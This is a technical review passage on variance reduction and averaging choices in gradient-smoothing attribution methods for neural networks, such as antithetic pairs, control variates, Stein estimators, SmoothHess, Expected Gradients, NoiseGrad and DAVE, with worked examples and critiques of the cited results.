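Pairs help if the odd part varies more than the even part, and at worst they double the variance.

For a single ReLU unit at its border ($x=0$), exactly one copy in each pair activates the unit, so the average is always one half, the correct value, and there is no sampling error. Pairing removes 19 per cent of the variance at $x=\sigma$ and only 2 per cent at $x=2\sigma$. The worst case is a narrow ramp centred on the input, where pairing doubles the variance because both copies always give the same gradient.

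Pairing each noise vector with its negative can make an average output more accurate without improving the average gradient. *Antithetic Noise in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that image generators turn such pairs into strongly negatively correlated outputs. In *Uncertainty-Aware Distribution-to-Distribution Flow Matching for Scientific Image Generation* (2026), pairs reduced the variance of an estimated mean output by a factor of 1.82 to 4.29 with the same number of samples. If the changes in a score under $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ always cancel, pairs average the score exactly. But the gradient is then the same at both points, because the derivative of an odd function is even, so the second sample adds no information about the average gradient.

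Pairs have shown smaller benefits for gradients. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) uses pairs to train a robot controller, which removed 17 per cent of one component of the gradient noise. *Stratified Multi-View Aggregation for Score Distillation* (2026) pairs camera views when optimising 3D objects with gradients from an image generator. The variance with two paired views was 1.04 to 1.26 times that with two independent views, a difference within the spread between scenes. Both papers average over randomness other than noise on a classifier's input, so they are only indirect evidence for smoothed gradients.

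### Control variates

A control variate is a quantity $h(\varepsilon)$ that depends on the same noise as the gradient and has a known mean $m$. For the derivative $g(\varepsilon)$ with respect to one pixel, the estimator is

$$\hat g_{\text{cv}}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\Big[g(\varepsilon_k)-c\,\big(h(\varepsilon_k)-m\big)\Big].$$

The correction has mean zero, so the estimate is unbiased for every fixed coefficient $c$. The variance of one corrected sample is

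$$\operatorname{Var}(g)-2c\operatorname{Cov}(g,h)+c^2\operatorname{Var}(h).$$

The variance is smallest at $c^*=\operatorname{Cov}(g,h)/\operatorname{Var}(h)$, the slope of a regression of $g$ on $h$. Its minimum value is $(1-\rho^2)\operatorname{Var}(g)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $g$ and $h$. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the variance, and a correlation of 0.99 removes 98 per cent of it.

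*Reducing Reparameterization Gradient Variance* (Miller, Foti and colleagues, 2017) uses a control variate in variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to a complicated one and also averages gradients over Gaussian noise. The control variate is the linear approximation of the gradient around the centre of the noise, $\nabla f(x)+H\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Its mean is $\nabla f(x)$. In some conditions, this method reduced the variance by a factor of 20 to 2,000 on hierarchical statistical models and a Bayesian neural network.

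This control variate has no effect for a ReLU classifier, because $H$ is zero and so the correction is also zero. *Approximation Based Variance Reduction for Reparameterization Gradients* (2020) makes the general point that the gain depends on how closely the approximate gradient follows the true one.

One can instead fit the slope over the whole noise distribution. *Amortized variance reduction for doubly stochastic objectives* (2020) uses a linear function of the noise as the control variate, which works well if the gradient is nearly linear in the noise. For all pixels together, the best coefficients form the matrix $\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon^\top]/\sigma^2$, which is generally not zero for ReLU networks. For a single unit, the correction removes 64 per cent of the variance at the border, 44 per cent at $x=\sigma$ and 13 per cent at $x=2\sigma$. Away from the border,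 it reduces variance more than antithetic pairs do, because it removes the linear part without doubling the variance of the even part.

The difficulty is that an image of 784 pixels requires 614,656 coefficients, so a regression on 50 samples can fit every sample exactly without finding the right ones. Fitting the coefficients to the same samples they are used to correct also introduces a bias. Using separate samples to fit them avoids this bias.

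A control variate with no matrix to fit is possible if only the gates of the first hidden layer respond to the noise:

$$h(\varepsilon)^\top=v^\top D_2(x)\,W_2\,D_1(x+\varepsilon)\,W_1.$$

The mean of the control variate $h$ has a formula, obtained by replacing the first-layer gates with their expected values. In a network with one hidden layer, the analogous $h$ is the gradient itself, so using it removes all sampling error. In a deeper network, the gain in accuracy shrinks as the noise flips more of the later gates, because $h$ then correlates less with the gradient.

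### Evenly spread noise

Independent random points form clumps and leave gaps. Quasi-Monte Carlo replaces them with evenly spread points between 0 and 1 and converts these to Gaussian noise using the inverse of the normal distribution function. A fixed set of points makes the estimate biased, so randomised quasi-Monte Carlo divides the space into cells of equal probability and draws one random point in each. The average over the cells equals the average over the whole distribution, which makes the estimate unbiased.

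The gain is large with one input. If we divide the noise into $n$ intervals of equal probability and draw one sample from each, a gate is constant in every interval except the one that contains its border. Only that interval causes error, so the typical error is at most $1/(2n)$. With 50 samples this is at most 0.01, compared with 0.05 for plain sampling at $x=\sigma$. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* stratified only the time at which training evaluates the model, and this halved the same component of gradient noise before it added antithetic pairs.

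High dimension removes most of this advantage. Dividing each of $d$ inputs into $k$ intervals gives $n=k^d$ cells. The border of a gate passes through a number of cells proportional to $k^{d-1}$, and each contributes a variance of at most $1/(4n^2)$. The variance therefore falls in proportion to

$$\frac{k^{d-1}}{n^2}=n^{-1-1/d}.$$

For a function without jumps, the values within a cell differ by an amount proportional to $1/k$, which gives the better rate $n^{-1-2/d}$. Jumps halve the extra exponent from $2/d$ to $1/d$, but both are negligible when $d$ is large. For 784 pixels, the exponent with jumps is −1.001 instead of −1, and even dividing each pixel's range into two intervals would require $2^{784}$ samples, about $10^{236}$.

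*Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation* (Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues, 2024) describes the gain as substantial even when the dimension $d$ is large. But it compares the variance with $1/\sqrt n$, which is the rate for plain sampling's typical error. The rate for plain sampling's variance is $1/n$, and compared with that, the advantage shrinks as $d$ grows.

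Latin hypercube sampling works with any number of samples. For each pixel, it draws the $n$ noise values from $n$ different intervals and shuffles their order independently of the other pixels. This removes nearly all the variance from the parts of the gradient that depend on one pixel's noise at a time, including everything linear in the noise, so it gives roughly the same benefit as the linear control variate without fitting any coefficients. The remaining variance comes from interactions between pixels.

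In deep networks, interactions can make up almost all of the variance. A path through $L$ units contributes to the gradient only if all $L$ gates are open. Suppose that each unit is exactly at its border and responds to a different pixel, so the path is open with probability $1/2^L$. The shares of the variance removed are then $1/(2^L-1)$ for antithetic pairs, $2L/\pi$ times as much for the linear control variate with ideal coefficients, and $L$ times as much for Latin hypercube sampling with many samples:

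| Gates on the path | Antithetic pairs | Linear control variate | Latin hypercube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 64% | 100% |
| 2 | 33% | 42% | 67% |
| 5 | 3% | 10% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1% |

These percentages don't predict how a real network behaves, because the units on a path feed into one another and share pixels. But they show why methods that work for one gate can fail for a product of ten. Flipping the sign of the noise, or knowing the noise of one pixel, gives little information about whether ten gates are open at once.

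### Estimating the gradient from outputs alone

Stein's lemma gives an estimator that needs no backward pass. Let $p$ be the density of the noise and write the smoothed function as an integral over noisy inputs $u=x+\varepsilon$:

$$f_\sigma(x)=\int f(u)\,p(u-x)\,du.$$

Only the density depends on $x$. For Gaussian noise its gradient is $\nabla_x\,p(u-x)=\frac{u-x}{\sigma^2}\,p(u-x)$, so

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x)=\int f(u)\,\frac{u-x}{\sigma^2}\,p(u-x)\,du=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon f(x+\varepsilon)]}{\sigma^2}.$$

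The derivation doesn't require differentiating $f$, so it also holds for step functions. In the terminology of *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019), this is a score-function estimator, and the average of sampled gradients is a pathwise estimator. In a remark, Petersen and colleagues divide by $\sigma$ instead of $\sigma^2$, which is correct only if $\varepsilon$ stands for the noise before scaling by $\sigma$.

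In practice, one subtracts a constant $c$, called a baseline, from every output:

$$\hat g_{\text{Stein}}=\frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^n\varepsilon_k\,\big[f(x+\varepsilon_k)-c\big].$$

The baseline $c$ leaves the expected value unchanged because the noise has mean zero. It is a control variate with $h=\varepsilon/\sigma^2$. *Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024) shows that the variance falls when $c$ is close to the function value. Another choice is the leave-one-out baseline, which subtracts the average of the other $n-1$ outputs from each output. The estimate stays unbiased because those other outputs do not depend on $\varepsilon_k$.

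A linear score with gradient $w$ shows the cost of doing without gradients. Every sampled gradient equals $w$, so averaging gradients has no sampling error at all. With the baseline $c=f(x)$, one term of the Stein estimator is $(w^\top\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon/\sigma^2$. Its variance, summed over all pixels, is

$$(d+1)\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

and without a baseline the variance is larger by $d\,f(x)^2/\sigma^2$. For 784 pixels, reducing the typical error to 10 per cent of the gradient's length takes 78,500 outputs even with the baseline. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels it takes about 15 million.

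The Stein estimator can have a lower variance than sampled gradients when the function is steep. Suppose the earlier ramp of width 0.001 lies along one pixel of an image, again with $\sigma=1$. A sampled gradient is either 0 or, very rarely, 1,000, which gives a variance of about 400. With a baseline of one half, the Stein estimate for this pixel has a variance of 0.09, but every other pixel adds 0.25 because its noise also multiplies the output. The total is 196 for 784 pixels and about 37,600 for the colour image, so the Stein estimator has the lower variance only below roughly 1,600 pixels.

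The Stein estimator is therefore still useful when backward passes are unavailable, when the output jumps, or when the function is very steep and has few inputs. Petersen and colleagues also think estimators that use only outputs are generally competitive only where gradients do not exist.

### The results of Petersen and colleagues

Petersen and colleagues compared baselines, antithetic pairs and quasi-Monte Carlo for the Stein estimator. Their test functions sort a short list of numbers or find the shortest path through a grid of costs. The outputs of both change only in jumps, so an average of sampled gradients would be zero. With Gaussian noise and about 1,000 samples, the average errors were:

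| Sampling method | Sorting, 3 inputs | Shortest path, 144 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, no baseline | 0.0084 | 6,801 |
| Plain, leave-one-out baseline | 0.0046 | 20.95 |
| Antithetic pairs, leave-one-out baseline | 0.0053 | 41.88 |
| Randomised Latin hypercube, leave-one-out baseline | 0.0030 | 20.68 |
| Randomised full grid, leave-one-out baseline | 0.0012 | not feasible |

The baseline matters most in the larger problem, which has 144 inputs. Latin hypercube sampling reduces the error by only 1 per cent there, compared with 35 per cent in the problem with three inputs, and the full grid is impossible because it would need at least $2^{144}$ points.

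Pairs help only if a baseline hasn't already removed the constant part of the output. For a linear function, a pair gives the same estimate as one sample with the baseline $f(x)$, but needs an extra output. Smaller errors also had little effect on the final task. In a benchmark that trains a network to sort images of numbers, the best sampling method with Gaussian noise and 256 samples reached 83.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.3 per cent for plain sampling. This difference was smaller than the spread between training runs.

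Later work on output-only estimators has continued to use pairs and to address the effect of dimension. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) uses the paired form, which multiplies the noise $\varepsilon$ by the difference $f(x+\varepsilon)-f(x-\varepsilon)$. *Complexity Guarantees for Zeroth-order Methods via Exponentially-shifted Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) estimates one derivative at a time. For pixel $i$, it shifts that pixel up in one copy and down in the other by $\sigma\sqrt{2v}$, where $v$ is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and adds the same Gaussian noise to the other pixels in both copies. The difference between the two outputs, divided by $\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}$, is an unbiased estimate of the smoothed derivative.

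For a linear score, the total variance of this estimate is $0.27\,\lVert w\rVert^2$ regardless of the number of pixels. But each estimate takes $2d$ outputs, and with the same number of outputs the Stein estimator with a baseline has a total variance of about $0.5\,\lVert w\rVert^2$. Most of the dependence on dimension has moved from the variance to the number of outputs. For an image classifier with a backward pass, averaging gradients still takes far less compute.

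### SmoothHess: second derivatives from gradient samples

Stein's lemma is more useful for second derivatives, which describe how features interact. If a pixel's derivative depends on the brightness of another pixel, the corresponding entry of the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) is not zero. In a ReLU network, averaging sampled Hessians gives zero, because the samples miss the jumps between linear regions. Torop and colleagues avoid this by applying the lemma to the gradient instead of the output:

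$$H_\sigma(x)=\nabla^2 f_\sigma(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\,\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)^\top\big]}{\sigma^2}.$$

The proof covers every Lipschitz continuous function, including ReLU networks. For a single ReLU unit, the formula gives $\varphi(x/\sigma)/\sigma$, the slope of the expected gate. $H_\sigma$ is also the coefficient matrix of the best linear control variate.

The SmoothHess algorithm draws noise vectors, computes the gradient at each noisy input, multiplies each noise vector by its gradient to form a $d\times d$ matrix, and averages these matrices. The exact Hessian is symmetric but a finite average generally isn't, so the last step averages the result with its transpose. The same gradients also give the SmoothGrad estimate with almost no extra computation.

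Torop and colleagues found that adding the negative of each noise vector can speed up convergence. Pairs suit this estimator better than they suit SmoothGrad. If no gate flips, every gradient equals the same vector $w$ and the correct Hessian is essentially zero, yet each sample contributes the matrix $\varepsilon w^\top/\sigma^2$, with a total variance of $d\,\lVert w\rVert^2/\sigma^2$. A pair contributes

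$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)-\nabla f(x-\varepsilon)\big]^\top}{2\sigma^2},$$

which is exactly zero in this case. The even part of the gradient, which pairs leave in SmoothGrad, is the part that they cancel here.

The paper proves that the error is at most $t$ with probability at least $1-\gamma$ if

$$n\ge\frac{4}{t^2}\left(C\sqrt d+\sqrt{\frac1c\ln\frac4\gamma}\right)^2,$$

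where the theorem takes the larger of two such expressions with different constants. The required number of samples thus grows in proportion to the number of pixels. The constants $C$ and $c$ depend on the network and the noise, so the bound does not yield an actual count, and the paper does not state how many noise samples its experiments used. With fewer samples than pixels, the estimate also cannot represent every possible Hessian. For example, 50 samples give a matrix of rank at most 100, while the true one for 784 pixels can have rank 784.

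The main experiment tested how well the smoothed derivatives predict the network's output near an input. Torop and colleagues built the quadratic approximation $f(x)+g_\sigma^\top\delta+\frac12\delta^\top H_\sigma\delta$ and measured its mean squared error over random changes $\delta$ within a ball. They matched the noise level to the radius $r$ of the ball by choosing $\sigma$ between $r/(2\sqrt d)$ and $r/\sqrt d$, since Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt d$. For the class score and a radius of 0.25, the errors were:

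| Approximation | MNIST digits, 5-layer network | CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.0042 | 0.30 | 3.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.0000045 | 0.013 | 0.00053 |
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 0.00000096 | 0.00098 | 0.00013 |

The usual alternative replaces every ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation, and differentiates the altered network. In the main comparison, SmoothHess with SmoothGrad had a lower error than the SoftPlus method in all 18 combinations of dataset, output and radius. In a small experiment, a network with two inputs learned the function $Kx_1x_2$, with $K$ equal to 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants. At the origin, SmoothHess gave an interaction of about 2.5, the average of the four values of $K$, except at very low noise levels. The SoftPlus method matched this average only in a narrow range of its smoothing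 parameter, because it smooths each unit separately instead of averaging evenly around the input.

Torop and colleagues also used the quadratic approximation to find small image changes that alter the classification. With changes of length 0.2 on CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 still assigned the original class to 38.5 per cent of images, compared with 42.0 per cent when they used SmoothGrad alone and 51.5 per cent when they used the plain gradient. With changes of length 1.0, SmoothGrad alone was more effective. It changed the class of every image, while the quadratic approximation left 4.5 per cent in their original class.

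Memory limits SmoothHess to fairly small inputs. The matrix for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 23 billion entries, which take up about 90 gigabytes at four bytes each. Torop and colleagues suggest estimating only its leading eigenvectors, the directions along which the smoothed gradient changes most, without storing the full matrix.

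## Choosing what to average over: noise, reference inputs, paths and weights

Antithetic pairs, control variates and evenly spread noise all estimate the same quantity, the smoothed gradient $g_\sigma(x)$ at a fixed noise level. Changing the noise level, or averaging over something other than input noise, changes the quantity being estimated, so sampling errors are no longer comparable. For the single ReLU unit at $x=1$, an average of 50 gates has a typical error of 0.05 when $\sigma=1$ and almost none when $\sigma=0.1$, because the gate is then open for every copy. But the average converges to 0.84 when $\sigma=1$ and to 1.00 when $\sigma=0.1$, so the smaller error at $\sigma=0.1$ does not make that average a better estimate of 0.84.

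### The noise level

With too little noise, the copies stay in the same few linear regions as the input, and the average keeps the abrupt changes that smoothing is meant to remove. With too much noise, the average loses the differences between inputs. The two-pixel network from the first section shows both effects:

| Noise level | Smoothed gradient at (0.6, 0.3) | Smoothed gradient at (0.7, 0.35) |
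|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (2.00, −2.00) | (−1.00, −5.00) |
| 0.1 | (1.25, −2.69) | (0.07, −3.90) |
| 1 | (−0.25, −2.58) | (−0.35, −2.74) |
| very large | (−0.50, −2.50) | (−0.50, −2.50) |

At the first input, pixel 1 raises the score under weak noise and lowers it under strong noise. All these values are exact, so more samples cannot show which sign is right.

The result in the last row holds more generally. A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so along almost every straight line away from the input, the gradient eventually stops changing. As $\sigma$ grows, the noisy copies lie further from the input, where the gradient depends only on the direction of the noise. The smoothed gradient therefore tends towards the same map for every image.

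Noise affects the classification long before this limit. In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) found that SmoothGrad's usual noise of 10 to 20 per cent is enough to move inputs across the decision boundary and significantly lower the network's accuracy. They suspect this is partly why SmoothGrad works, because the class probability changes most steeply near the boundary. If so, the average describes the boundary as well as the input's immediate surroundings.

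### AdaptGrad: a separate noise level for each feature

*Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (2024), the preprint of *AdaptGrad*, notes that researchers set SmoothGrad's noise level by hand or by a rule of thumb. The same level applies to every pixel, although a black pixel, unlike a grey one, cannot get darker without leaving the valid range. If pixel values cover that range evenly, 10 per cent noise pushes about 8 per cent of them out of it, and 20 per cent noise about 16 per cent. *AdaptGrad* (NeurIPS 2025) argues that these out-of-range values add noise of their own to the map. This is plausible, since training never included such values and so did little to shape the gradients there.

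AdaptGrad therefore chooses the noise for each feature so that the noisy value stays in range with a set probability $c$, such as 0.95. Let $d_i$ be the distance from pixel $i$ to the nearer end of the range, and let $\xi$ be standard normal noise. For a symmetric interval of this width, the average is

$$g_A(x)=\mathbb{E}\,[\nabla f(x+\sigma(x)\odot\xi)],\qquad \sigma_i(x)=\frac{d_i}{z_c},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $z_c$ is 1.96 for $c=0.95$. On a scale from 0 to 255, a mid-grey pixel gets a noise level of 65, a pixel of value 20 gets 10, and a black or white pixel gets none. SmoothGrad with 10 per cent noise would give each of them 25.5. Both methods take the same computation per sample.

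The rule has side effects. Most pixels of a handwritten digit are completely black, so AdaptGrad adds noise only to the grey edges of the strokes, and for a purely black-and-white image it returns the plain gradient. The noise level now also depends on the input, which breaks the identity between the average gradient and the gradient of the average. Differentiating the average output with respect to pixel $i$ gives

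$$\mathbb{E}\big[\partial_i f(x+\sigma(x)\odot\xi)\,\big(1+\sigma_i'(x_i)\,\xi_i\big)\big],$$

and AdaptGrad leaves out the term with $\sigma_i'$.

*AdaptGrad* reports, based on visual comparisons and numerical measures, that its method removes almost all the noise in plain gradients and does so better than the baselines. One of these measures is sparseness, the degree to which a map concentrates on a few pixels. Higher sparseness is weak evidence of less noise, because weaker smoothing can also make a map sparser. For example, Bykov and colleagues measured a sparseness of 0.63 for the plain gradient and 0.53 for SmoothGrad.

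The confidence level also remains a free parameter. Zhou and colleagues had already used a confidence level to set the width of the noise distribution. On a photograph of a cat, they found the map decent at a level of 0.9, but at 0.95 it lost some detail at the cat's edge.

### Reference inputs

Noise around the input misses features whose effect has levelled off. The function $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$ rises with slope 1 until $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ its gradient is 0, and a noise level of 0.1 does not change that, although the output is 1 higher than at $x=0$. Integrated Gradients captures this difference by comparing the input with a reference input $x'$, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line between them and multiplies by the change in each feature:

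$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x;x')=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\partial_i f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

In the example with $x'=0$, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the attribution is $2\times\tfrac12=1$. The attributions of all features add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness.

With a black reference image, every black pixel gets a score of zero, however much the network relies on it. Averaging over many reference images avoids this, but Integrated Gradients takes 20 to 300 gradients per reference, so 100 references would need between 2,000 and 30,000. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, merge the two averages into one. Their method, Expected Gradients, draws a new reference from the training data $D$ and a new position on the line for every gradient:

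$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\Big[(x_i-x'_i)\,\partial_i f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\Big].$$

Now $n$ samples need $n$ gradients and cover up to $n$ references. Erion and colleagues used 100 samples for their image maps.

Expected Gradients differs from a smoothed gradient even for a linear score $w^\top x$. The smoothed gradient for feature $i$ is $w_i$, and a single sample gives it exactly. The Expected Gradients score is $w_i(x_i-m_i)$, where $m_i$ is the feature's mean in the training data. Estimating this score from $n$ samples gives a typical error of $|w_i|s_i/\sqrt n$, where $s_i$ is the feature's standard deviation.

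Expected Gradients scored higher than Integrated Gradients on 17 of 18 benchmark measures with synthetic data. Most margins were small, such as 3.73 against 3.67 on a measure where the plain gradient scored 0.10. Erion and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00007, but their test treats the 18 measures as independent. Because all of them evaluate the same attributions on related tasks, the consistent lead is less conclusive than the p-value implies.

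### One sample per image during training

Erion and colleagues propose Expected Gradients mainly for use during training. They add to the training loss a penalty on the attributions, such as the sum of absolute differences between the scores of neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth maps. Doing this with Integrated Gradients would take hundreds of extra gradients per training step. With Expected Gradients, one sample per image in each batch was enough, adding only one gradient call per step. Over a full pass through the data, every training image also serves as a reference.

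Erion and colleagues attribute this to averaging over many training steps. That averaging reduces the penalty's random error but not its bias, because the penalty takes absolute values before averaging. If the difference between two neighbouring scores alternates between 11 and −9, like the derivative in the earlier example, the average penalty is 10, although the exact scores differ by 1. Training therefore also penalises the spread between samples. This may well be useful, but it isn't the same as smoothing the exact Expected Gradients map.

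On CIFAR-10 photographs, the penalty produced visibly smoother maps, and at high levels of added noise the network trained with the penalty was more than twice as accurate as one trained without it. On clean images, accuracy fell from 93 to 85 per cent. Erion and colleagues had chosen the strength of the penalty to allow accuracy to fall by up to 10 per cent. When they limited the fall to 1 per cent, robustness improved only modestly.

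### Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, keep a single reference image but vary the starting point along the line from it to the input. If $s$ is a random position on this line, the attribution is

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{IG}_i\big(x;\,x'+s(x-x')\big)\big]=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 G(\alpha)\,\partial_i f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha,$$

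where $G(\alpha)$ is the probability that $s$ is at most $\alpha$. The formula holds because an integral that starts at $s$ includes the gradient at $\alpha$ only if $s$ comes before $\alpha$. For uniform starting points, $G(\alpha)=\alpha$, so gradients near the reference count for little and gradients near the input count almost fully.

This makes random sampling unnecessary. A weighted sum over $m$ evenly spaced points needs $m$ gradients, the same number as Integrated Gradients, and for smooth models its error falls as $1/m$ instead of the $1/\sqrt m$ of random sampling. The same rate holds for a ReLU network because its gradient jumps only finitely often along the line. The error is then proportional to the total size of the jumps, which can be very large when gradients shatter.

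The paper's variance theorem models the gradient along the line as a smooth signal plus white noise, so the noise at any two different points is uncorrelated. The variance of the attribution is then $\int_0^1 G(\alpha)^2\,d\alpha$ times that of Integrated Gradients, and this factor is one third for uniform starting points.

But the weights shrink the signal as well. If the true gradient is constant along the line, the attribution halves, because $\int_0^1\alpha\,d\alpha=\tfrac12$. The noise shrinks only to $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$ of its original size, so it grows by 15 per cent relative to the signal. Dividing every Integrated Gradients score by two would give the same signal with a quarter of the original variance, rather than a third. The weighting helps only if the signal is concentrated near the input. For example, when the gradient grows in proportion to $\alpha$, the signal shrinks to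 two thirds and the relative noise falls by 13 per cent.

The white-noise assumption is also doubtful for trained networks. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each linear region, so nearby points on the line share the same fluctuation. If a fluctuation were constant along the whole line, the variance and the squared signal would both fall to a quarter.

The experiments do not test this assumption. Kamalov and colleagues took three functions of three variables, added independent Gaussian noise to their gradients and measured variance ratios between 0.334 and 0.339 over 1,000 trials. This confirms the calculation for white noise but provides little evidence about the fluctuations in a real classifier.

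### NoiseGrad and FusionGrad

Instead of changing the input, one can change the network. NoiseGrad multiplies every weight by a random factor close to 1, and FusionGrad adds input noise as well:

$$\mathrm{NG}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\eta\,[\nabla_x f(x;\,W\odot\eta)],\qquad \mathrm{FG}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,\eta}\,[\nabla_x f(x+\varepsilon;\,W\odot\eta)],$$

where $W$ stands for all the weights and the entries of $\eta$ are independent Gaussian factors with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma_W$. Bykov and colleagues present this as a crude approximation to sampling from the networks that would fit the training data about equally well.

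Weight noise and input noise affect the gates differently. Input noise changes a first-layer unit's input $w^\top x$ by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma\lVert w\rVert$, regardless of the image. Under weight noise, the standard deviation is $\sigma_W\lVert w\odot x\rVert$, so zero-valued pixels contribute nothing and bright pixels contribute most.

Bykov and colleagues choose $\sigma_W$ by raising it until the network loses 5 per cent of its accuracy above chance. For example, a ten-class classifier with 95 per cent accuracy is 85 points above chance, so its accuracy can fall to 90.75 per cent. For FusionGrad, they suggest halving both noise levels.

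"NoiseGrad: Enhancing Explanations by Introducing Stochasticity to Model Weights" describes ten samples as sufficient, although its example maps for NoiseGrad kept improving up to 25 samples. FusionGrad combines every noisy input with every noisy network, so ten of each require 100 gradients. Sampling the weights also takes more computation than sampling the input, because a network usually has many more weights than an image has pixels.

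For the main test, Bykov and colleagues pasted handwritten digits onto unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs, so that the background carried no information about the class. They trained a ResNet-9 on these images and evaluated the maps for 256 of them:

| Method | Localisation | Faithfulness | Sensitivity | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.73 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.63 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.53 |
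| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.58 |
| FusionGrad | 0.84 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.57 |

Localisation is the share of the highest-ranked pixels that lie in a box around the digit, and a random ranking would score 0.25. Faithfulness is the correlation between the attributions of a group of pixels and the drop in the score from blackening them. Sensitivity is the largest change in the map when the input changes slightly, so lower values are better.

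The clearest gain is in sensitivity. The differences in faithfulness are small compared with the spread of about 0.15 between images, and SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad have almost the same localisation scores. The 5 per cent rule came from experiments on the same dataset, which favours the methods that use it, although the paper reports similar tendencies on ImageNet. None of the four measures shows how accurately ten samples estimate the NoiseGrad average.

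### DAVE: averaging over rotations and shifts

Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and use attention to determine how strongly each patch draws on the others. Their gradient maps often show the grid of patches. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) removes this pattern by rotating, shifting and sometimes mirroring the image, computing a map for each version, undoing the transformation on each map and averaging the results. The grid stays fixed while the object moves, so undoing the transformations aligns the object across the maps but not the grid.

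DAVE doesn't average the full gradient. It writes each layer as $L(X)X+B$, where $X$ is the layer's input, $B$ is a constant and the matrix $L(X)$ itself depends on the input. The derivative has one part from the factor $X$ and another from the change in $L(X)$, and DAVE discards the second. For the activation function GELU, $x\,\Phi(x)$, the full derivative at $x=1$ is $0.84+0.24$, and DAVE keeps only 0.84. For a ReLU unit the discarded part is zero, because the gate is constant on either side of the border. If $A(x)$ denotes the remaining derivative of the class score and $\tau$ a random transformation, the map is

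$$\mathrm{DAVE}(x)=x\odot\mathbb{E}_{\tau,\varepsilon}\Big[\tau^{-1}A\big(\tau(x+\varepsilon)\big)\Big].$$

Rotations go up to 20 degrees in either direction, shifts go up to a tenth of the image, and half of the copies are mirrored. For standard transformers, the noise step also fades the image, giving the noisy copy $(1-t)x+\sqrt{1-(1-t)^2}\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise and $t$ lies between 0 and 0.5. At $t=0.5$, the image has half its original strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87. The average therefore covers much more than a small neighbourhood of the input.

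Wróbel and colleagues used 50 samples, each with one forward and one backward pass, and saw no improvement in their evaluation measures from using more. They also tracked how much each new sample changed the running average, but that change understates the average's error. If a single map typically deviates from the mean by $s$, the $n$-th sample moves the average by about $s/n$, while the average is still off by about $s/\sqrt n$. After 100 samples, the error is about ten times the last change.

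One test arranges four ImageNet photographs in a square and measures how much of the positive attribution falls on the photograph of the target class. On the transformer DeiT-III-B/16, DAVE reached 65.8 per cent, the best competing method 53.8 per cent and SmoothGrad 31.5 per cent, where chance is 25 per cent. A second test measures the share of attribution inside a box around the object. DAVE led on three of four standard transformers and came third on the other, ViT-B/16. DAVE differs from SmoothGrad in the derivative, the transformations, the noise and the multiplication by the input, so these comparisons do not show how much the transformations contribute.

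### WassersteinGrad: when attributions move

All the averages so far combine maps pixel by pixel. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* questions this step for weather models, arguing that noise moves attributions as well as changing their strength. In a network with max pooling, for example, only the largest value in each small window passes on a gradient, so a noise spike can divert the gradient to a neighbouring position.

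The paper reports this effect in a forecasting model for France, with rainfall around Paris as the output and high-altitude wind as the input. Noise that raised the forecast error by less than 1 per cent shifted the centre of the attribution map by 10 to 15 kilometres on average. The map's peak moved by about 32 kilometres for a one-hour forecast and by up to 115 kilometres for a five-hour forecast.

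WassersteinGrad replaces the average with a Wasserstein barycentre. It takes the absolute values of each noisy gradient map $G_k$ and scales them to add up to 1, which gives a distribution $\mu_k$ over the grid points. It then looks for the distribution that one can turn into all the others with the least transport:

$$\mu^*=\arg\min_\mu\sum_{k=1}^{N}W_2^2(\mu,\mu_k).$$

Here $W_2^2$ is the smallest total, over all ways of moving one distribution onto another, of each amount moved times the square of the distance it moves. If one map has a single spot at position 10 and another has one at position 20, the ordinary average has both spots at half strength, while the barycentre has one spot at position 15. The barycentre is sensible if noise has displaced a single feature, but misleading if the network uses two, because neither map contains anything at position 15.

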